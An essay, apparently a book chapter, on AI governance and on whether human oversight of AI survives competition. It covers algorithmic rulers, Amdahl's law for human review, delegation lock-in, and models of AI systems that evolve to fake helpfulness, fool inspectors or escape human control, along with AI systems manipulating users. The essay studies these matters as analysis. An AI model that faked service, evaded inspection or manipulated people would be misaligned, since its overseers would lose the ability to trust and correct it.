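Suppose a tax office uses a program to choose whom to audit. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they don't need to follow every calculation. Telling them that it picks the people most likely to be cheating isn't enough. Examining the factors is difficult if they are a trade secret, if the program found its own patterns in the data, or if it depends on a dozen other programs.

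Danaher doubts that human review solves the problem. Either nobody can understand the algorithm, or only a few experts can, and then citizens must defer to the experts. Giving everyone a personal AI to explain the government's algorithms wouldn't help much either, because most people would depend on whoever built their AI. This is a problem for Buterin's plan for a more democratic DAO, which relies on personal AIs.

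Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity is not wrong in itself but makes a government illegitimate when it leads to violations of the government's obligations and the public's rights. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such obligations, so Volkov thinks critics need a different argument against it. But at present some agency always chooses to use the algorithm, and that agency has obligations. If a tax office can't tell a citizen why it is auditing her, it has failed her. Volkov's reply matters more for a future system that governs without human officials.

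#### A system that governs better than parliament

Suppose such a system governs a country better than any parliament could. It reduces poverty and disease, treats everyone fairly and never seeks more power. It also explains its decisions clearly enough that citizens understand everything it does, but they can't change any of it.

People who judge governments only by results have no objection to this system. If it saves 10,000 lives a year that a parliament would have lost, anyone who wants the parliament back has to justify those deaths. A patient's right to refuse an operation is not enough to justify them, because a patient who refuses risks only her own life, while voters also risk the lives of people who voted the other way. Equality is not enough either, because citizens are also equal when none of them has a say.

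The remaining objection is that the citizens no longer govern themselves. Self-government is hard to weigh against lives saved, but a country seldom has to choose between them. A parliament could adopt the system's proposals by default and keep the power to reject them or switch the system off. Many parliaments already let an independent central bank set interest rates under a law they can change. The country would lose some of the benefit whenever parliament rejected a good proposal, but probably much less than if it had no system.

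Citizens have a right to self-government, but it doesn't automatically extend to every official who approves an AI's decisions. A bail judge has no personal right to jail people on a hunch. The public gave her power so that she could do a job. Her veto is therefore justified only if it improves decisions or makes her answerable for them. If it does neither, the public can withdraw it without giving up its own right to decide how bail works.

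### Whether human values are safe to follow

Wei Dai, who argued that AI systems might merge their goals, has also asked whether it is safe to tie AI to human values. Machine-learning systems often work well on inputs like those they were trained on and fail badly on unfamiliar ones. He suspects that human values have the same weakness, because people formed them in a narrow range of circumstances.

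An AI that faithfully served its user could therefore still do harm. It might give people power faster than their moral ideas could develop, or invent pleasures they couldn't resist. When asked for advice, it might sincerely offer a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument. Other AI systems would manipulate people on purpose. Wei Dai expects these systems to have an advantage over any AI defending those people, because a manipulator can easily test whether its target has changed his mind, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

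One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem to have feelings have evolved by accident. May the player shut it down? Does it matter whether she saves the game first, if she never means to resume it? If the computer is running two identical copies of the game, may she shut one down? Few people have firm intuitions about these questions. Leaving everything running isn't necessarily the safe choice either, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

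Other participants thought Wei Dai was too pessimistic. One pointed out that human reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those in which it evolved. Another trusted gut feeling more than reflection, because gut feeling makes people recoil when a grand theory implies they should kill a whole class of people. Wei Dai replied that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but that they are sometimes both wrong at the same time.

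Dale and Saad raise a related doubt in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Natural selection shaped some human values, and it favours whatever helps people have descendants, whether or not that is morally right. A preference for one's own group over strangers might be one such value. They concede that it isn't obvious what AI should follow instead.

Wei Dai has suggested aligning an AI with idealised people who have all the time and safety they need to work out what they value. The AI would learn from real people at first. If they became corrupted, it could stop relying on them and work out for itself what the idealised people would want. This might protect human values, but it would give the AI the last word, because it could ignore people once it judged them corrupt. An AI with bad goals would have a strong incentive to judge them that way.

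### Majorities that wrong minorities

Voters can use their power unjustly even when their values are settled and the question is familiar. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in federal elections. An AI tied to that electorate's judgement would have continued to deny half the population the vote.

Diversity offers small groups little protection. If a minority makes up 2 per cent of the population, a randomly chosen jury of 12 has a 78 per cent chance (0.98¹²) of including no one from that minority. Even on a larger jury, minority members would be outvoted, and an AI that learned to predict the jury would repeat the injustice in every decision it made.

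Switzerland also shows why a fallible standard may still be worth keeping. Denying women the vote was a serious mistake, but it could still be corrected. In 1971, after years of argument, Swiss men voted by about two to one to give women the vote.

The perfect ruler of the earlier example has no such remedy if it goes wrong. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a fault turns it against the people it governs, and nobody can switch it off. After 70 years, the chance that this has happened is about 50 per cent. A parliament will make many more mistakes in that time, but it can reverse most of them. Human government has less of an advantage where its mistakes are irreversible, such as those that cause deaths.

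More time would help with some of those cases. Sweden changes its constitution only if parliament passes the same amendment twice with a general election in between. A country could apply a similar rule before, for instance, giving AI systems control of its army. Delay also gives manipulation time to wear off, since most of the effect of a single AI conversation on people's opinions had faded after five to ten months. Delay would help less against an assistant that repeated its case every day, or in an emergency.

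Some rights should not depend on a vote. In the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men still refused women the cantonal vote in April 1990, and the country's supreme court overruled them that November. Majorities and their representatives can also vote away the means of correcting themselves. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without it. Germany's present constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy.

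Designers could likewise build AI systems to refuse certain orders, however many people supported them. But somebody has to write the list of forbidden orders, and if nobody can change it, its mistakes become permanent. This danger is smaller if the list is short and mostly protects what people need to discover and correct their mistakes, such as free speech, fair trials and regular elections. It should also protect people's lives, since people killed because of a bad decision can't argue for a different one later.

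## Whether human involvement survives speed and competition

Juries, second votes and required approvals all take time, and a rival that does without them can use that time to get ahead. Buterin acknowledged this objection himself in his 2023 essay. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Human review takes time.
2. Whoever drops it gains an advantage over those who keep it.
3. Those who keep it must then drop it too, or lose out.
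4. Human involvement therefore disappears, above all where the stakes are high, because competition is fiercest there.

### What five hours of human work cost

Gene Amdahl, an American computer engineer, argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds a computer up less than people expect, because some of the work can't be shared out. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to people working with AI. If people keep a share *h* of the original working time and AI does the rest *k* times faster, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

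1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and people still do five hours of the work. An AI that works a hundred times faster does the other 95 hours' work in 57 minutes, so the project takes just under six hours, about 17 times faster than before. If the AI did all the work, the project would take one hour. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring the project below five hours while people do their part, so the most it could speed the project up is 20 times.

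| Share of the original time that people keep | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5 per cent | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 per cent | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 per cent | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

The same five hours of human review put a firm further behind as AI improves. If AI is ten times faster than people, a rival without review finishes in 10 hours and the firm in 14.5. If AI is a thousand times faster, the rival finishes in six minutes and the firm still needs more than five hours.

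However, the formula assumes that all work stops while people think. If the AI starts on another project in the meantime, the firm may finish as many projects as its rival, though each one finishes later. Other steps are often slow too. If 30 of the 100 hours are spent waiting for a chemical reaction, the project takes 35.7 hours with people, only 16 per cent more than the 30.7 hours it takes without them. Review therefore adds proportionally little time in much of medicine and construction, but a lot in software, share trading and defence against hackers.

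### Whether the faster rival wins

A faster firm also makes mistakes faster. Suppose it completes six projects in the time its careful competitor takes for one, and each project earns $1,000. Two per cent of the fast firm's projects fail, and 0.5 per cent of the careful firm's do. The fast firm earns more unless each failure costs more than about $43,500.

In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes and soon had to sell itself to a competitor. Reckless firms lose out to competitors when their mistakes hurt them, as Knight's did, but they keep the advantage of speed when the harm falls on customers or strangers.

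Trading also shows that a system can still have safeguards without human approval of each action. People can't approve trades that take thousandths of a second, but exchanges can halt trading automatically. When American share prices collapsed within minutes on 6 May 2010, an automatic rule stopped one important futures market for five seconds, and prices there began to recover. The halt applied to everyone in that market, so no trader gained by ignoring it. People were over the loop because they had written the rule in advance.

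### Checking as a prisoner's dilemma

Even if everyone would be better off with careful checking, each firm may gain by skipping it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, the same trap that the two AI systems faced in their bargain over ships and bridges. With illustrative numbers, two consultancies that use AI to write reports might earn the following:

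| | Rival checks its reports | Rival delegates everything |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks its reports | 3 | 0 |
| Firm delegates everything | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by delegating. The rival reasons the same way, and each earns 1 instead of 3.

Hila allows that some users start out careful. Users change their habits according to how far they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. People who care most about output tend to settle into accepting whatever the AI produces. Those who want to understand the subject, or who distrust the AI, keep checking at least the important parts. But if most of their competitors delegate, they may have to do the same to keep up, a result Hila calls delegation lock-in.

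Lock-in can persist even as the work gets worse. In Hila's formula, the benefit of a way of working is the quality of the result divided by the effort, plus a bonus for working the way others do. Suppose a checked report has a quality of 100 and takes four hours, while one delegated without checking has a quality of 80 and takes one hour. Before any bonus, checking yields 25 per hour and delegating yields 80. If errors then spread and people lose the skill to spot them, the quality of unchecked reports might fall to 40. Delegating would still yield 40 per hour, so nobody would have a reason to go back to checking.

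Checking survives in two of the outcomes Hila considers. In the first, enough people value understanding or accuracy to keep checking, and colleagues who discuss how to use AI come to expect it of each other. This norm can sustain itself in a small team with a shared goal, because a member who breaks it does worse than one who follows it. In the second, institutions change the incentives by imposing audits, penalties and rules on recording where information came from. Hila's model is not based on data, and its payoffs are assumptions. It also treats checking as largely the individual user's choice, whereas an employer can often order staff to check or leave them no time to do so.

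### When AI systems depend on people

People can also influence AI through what they choose to support. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems as a population that evolves according to which kinds get the most copies deployed. Each copy either uses all its resources to replicate or gives up a fraction *c* of them to do something useful for people. Helping people looks like a losing strategy, because copies that don't help multiply faster.

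It can still pay because of shared failures. Copies of one model depend on the same files and data centres, so a single fault can disable all of them. Suppose this happens with probability *p* in each round of training and deployment, and people then repair only the copies that helped them. A model family with no helpful copies would die out at the first fault. If a share *f* of the copies help, a fault leaves the family with a size proportional to *f*, and an ordinary round makes it grow in proportion to 1 − *fc*. Apart from a constant, its average growth rate is

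*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *fc*)

which is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*. With a fault in 2 per cent of rounds and a cost of 10 per cent, evolution favours a family in which 20 per cent of the copies help people.

That is the best case without any other reward. With the same two numbers, Lo and Zhao's full formula gives these results:

| How accurately people direct repairs to helpful copies | AI's own repair capacity, compared with people's | Share of copies that help |
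|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None | 20 per cent |
| 90 per cent | None | 8 per cent |
| 85 per cent | None | None |
| 100 per cent | One tenth | 10 per cent |
| 100 per cent | One quarter | None |

Dependence on people is therefore not enough to make AI systems serve them. People also have to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones, and both the dependence and this judgment can weaken. AI systems may become better at repairing themselves, or so numerous that people can repair only a small fraction of them. Judging which systems are helpful takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so people gain by leaving it to others. In the model, people keep judging only if those who do it get enough extra benefit and enough people already do it.

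An extension of the model includes people who keep the ability to work without AI. Keeping it puts them at a disadvantage in normal times but protects them when AI fails. The share of people who keep it settles at the probability of a serious failure divided by the size of the disadvantage. If the probability is 10 per cent per human generation and the disadvantage is 30 per cent, a third of people keep the ability. As AI becomes more reliable, that share shrinks, and so does people's power to restrict AI systems that misbehave.

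Lo and Zhao treat these habits as inherited traits that spread through reproduction, which poorly describes how a hospital or a parliament changes its rules. Companies also choose which models to copy, and may care about things other than replication. The numbers are guesses too, and when Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of them, evolution favoured enough help to sustain the human population in only 2.4 per cent. The figure rose to 36 per cent when people also rewarded helpful copies between failures, with a bonus worth 20 per cent of a copy's normal output. They warn that neither figure is a probability of what will happen.

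The model suggests that people's standing depends less on matching AI's speed than on supplying something AI can't get elsewhere. In the model, AI systems that can't repair themselves at all can't drive people to extinction, because their own numbers would fall as people became too few to repair them.

### How much work already runs without review

Anthropic measured how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, in "Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice" (February 2026). New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They still seem to supervise the agent, but by monitoring it and stepping in when needed (on the loop) rather than by approving each action (in the loop). Anthropic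 was studying its own product, and the figures don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

Research is harder to supervise in this way. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a famous unsolved problem in mathematics in September 2026, according to Lo and Zhao. Checking each agent's work for one minute a day would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. The number of agents is also self-reported, and it doesn't show how much of their work people reviewed. Mathematicians don't need to follow every agent if they can check the final proof.

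Lo and Zhao's own paper is a smaller example. They disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model and derive several of its results, and had each AI check the other's work. Lo and Zhao set the question, edited between rounds, reviewed the final draft and accept full responsibility for it. But AI models did some of the checking, and they may share blind spots.

### Keeping people for the most important decisions

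If people did work that took up 0.1 per cent of the project's original time instead of 5 per cent, and an AI did the rest a hundred times faster, the whole project would run 91 times faster, compared with 100 times faster without people. Keeping people only for rare, high-stakes decisions would therefore remove most of the competitive disadvantage of involving them.

Human involvement works best where the person's job is to refuse, because correcting errors requires knowing more about what the AI has done. If a person spends 0.1 per cent of the time the work used to take, they have six minutes to judge what used to be 100 hours of work.

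Asking people to make fewer decisions would reduce approval fatigue but also give them less practice. Hila includes a strategy of checking only when the stakes are high, but warns that hurried users who apply it superficially often slip back into accepting everything. A firm under pressure can also relabel decisions as routine until hardly any reach a person.

### Making review a legal or insurance condition

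Large airliners have had capable autopilots for decades, yet regulators still require two pilots. The second pilot is expensive, but an airline can't undercut its competitors by flying with only one, because the rule applies to every airline. This is direct evidence that competition doesn't always remove people.

In the example of the two consultancies, an expected penalty of more than 2 for delegating everything would make checking the better choice whatever the rival did. If auditors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 20. Auditors also have to be able to tell whether the checking is real, or firms will pay someone just to click "approve".

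Heavier penalties can encourage AI systems to fake serving people. Lo and Zhao give an example in which serving people reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. A penalty that cuts growth by less than about 12 per cent is too weak to stop systems from serving only themselves. Above about 56 per cent, faking becomes the best strategy, because inspectors sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake but never penalise successful fakes. More accurate inspectors would widen the range of penalties for which honesty is the best strategy.

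Insurers have their own reason to inspect, since they pay for accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover an AI agent that can move large sums without human approval. But the insurer would drop this condition if it found that approvals made no difference to claims. Insurers also have little reason to worry about a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway.

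Neither laws nor insurance binds everyone. Armies don't buy liability cover, criminals ignore it, and a company may move to a country with weaker rules.

### Agreeing on a slower pace

Rivals that would lose too much by slowing down alone might slow down together. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier to sustain when the same parties meet repeatedly, and Hila cites Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs that answered cooperation with cooperation did well. Suppose the two consultancies agree to check their reports, and each will delegate permanently if the other cheats. A consultancy that cheats earns 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Keeping the agreement then earns at least as much on average as cheating if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another.

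A race for powerful AI may not offer that chance. If one developer expects a short burst of secret work to give it a permanent lead, the threat of later retaliation does little to deter it. An agreement on pace therefore depends on detecting cheating before it produces a decisive lead. A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. If a rival's capability doubles every year, it improves by about 12 per cent during a two-month pause. A developer might accept that to fix a dangerous fault, but probably not as a permanent way of working.

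States have agreed to slow an arms race before. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that limited their battleships and largely stopped them from building new ones. Battleships were hard to hide and took years to build, so the signatories could see whether others were complying. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the countries competed to build those instead. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An agreement that limited only the largest AI training runs could similarly push developers towards other ways of improving their systems.

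A pause would have a more lasting effect if people used it to build better ways of inspecting AI, or to put review rules in place for when it ends. In Lo and Zhao's model, controls can make helpful AI systems common, but these systems become less common after the controls end unless people keep rewarding them. If helping reduces a system's success by 5 per cent in each round of training and brings no advantage, the ratio of fully helpful systems to selfish ones falls to about 8 per cent of its former value after 50 rounds.

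### Making people faster

Buterin's 2023 essay followed a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Fortune (2023) reported that Buterin endorsed much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but asked for more caution about AI. His most radical answer to the problem of speed, also in the essay, was that people would have to become more closely joined to their machines. He reasoned that unless a world government could stop every small group with a few computers, someone would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and no group of people using tools with their hands could keep up.

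He proposed starting with brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer. They could cut the time for an exchange from seconds to milliseconds and make it easier to ask for facts or advice. Later steps might improve the brain biologically or move minds entirely onto computers, which he called uploading. ForkLog reports that he saw controlled merging as the most natural way to have superintelligence while leaving people real influence over the world.

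Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, suspected that merging with AI was a vain hope. He also wondered why people shouldn't enjoy themselves like children while AI does the work. Buterin answered that many people who could afford to retire keep working because they want to achieve things. Wiblin thought that such people get more than their share of attention, and that many others are happy with a quiet life.

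A faster connection alone would help much less than the change from seconds to milliseconds suggests. Suppose one of the five human hours in the project is spent typing and reading, and the other four thinking. If an implant made the typing and reading a thousand times faster, the project would shrink from 5.95 hours to 4.95, and the speed-up would rise from 17 to 20. To reach 50, the person would have to do the four hours of thinking in about one. An implant could make that possible by letting the AI do more of the thinking, but the person would then contribute less of the judgement.

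#### Whether merged people would still be separate

Suppose a thousand people have implants that all run the same model. If each person's judgement gives equal weight to their own view and the model's, and the errors in these views are unrelated and equally large, any two people's errors will have a correlation of 0.5. The thousand people then count as at most two independent judges. If the model supplies 90 per cent of each judgement, the correlation rises to 0.99 and they count as barely more than one. Merging people with AI in this way would produce the uniformity that human involvement is supposed to prevent, unless the implants ran different models or learned mainly from their owners.

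People's interests might stay separate for longer, since people who merge with AI would still have their own bodies and families. But refusing to cooperate would be harder for someone whose implant needs the vendor's updates. A household can unplug an assistant and manage without it, but someone who has relied on an implant for years might lose much of her memory or skill by switching it off. If the vendor could change how the implant works, it might also weaken her wish to refuse.

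According to CryptoSlate, Buterin worried that merging humans with AI could be irreversible and give more power to people who are already powerful. He wanted a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work rather than closed companies and investment funds. He also thought that AI closely tied to a human user was less risky than AI acting independently. Open software that runs on the owner's device would make it harder for a vendor to control everyone at once, but competitive pressure would remain because an AI with no human part could still be faster than a merged person.

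Uploading might remove that disadvantage by letting a human mind run at a computer's speed. But an uploaded mind would be software, so someone could copy or edit it. A thousand copies of one person would start with the same memories, opinions and blind spots, and a proof-of-personhood scheme would need a rule for whether they get one vote or a thousand.
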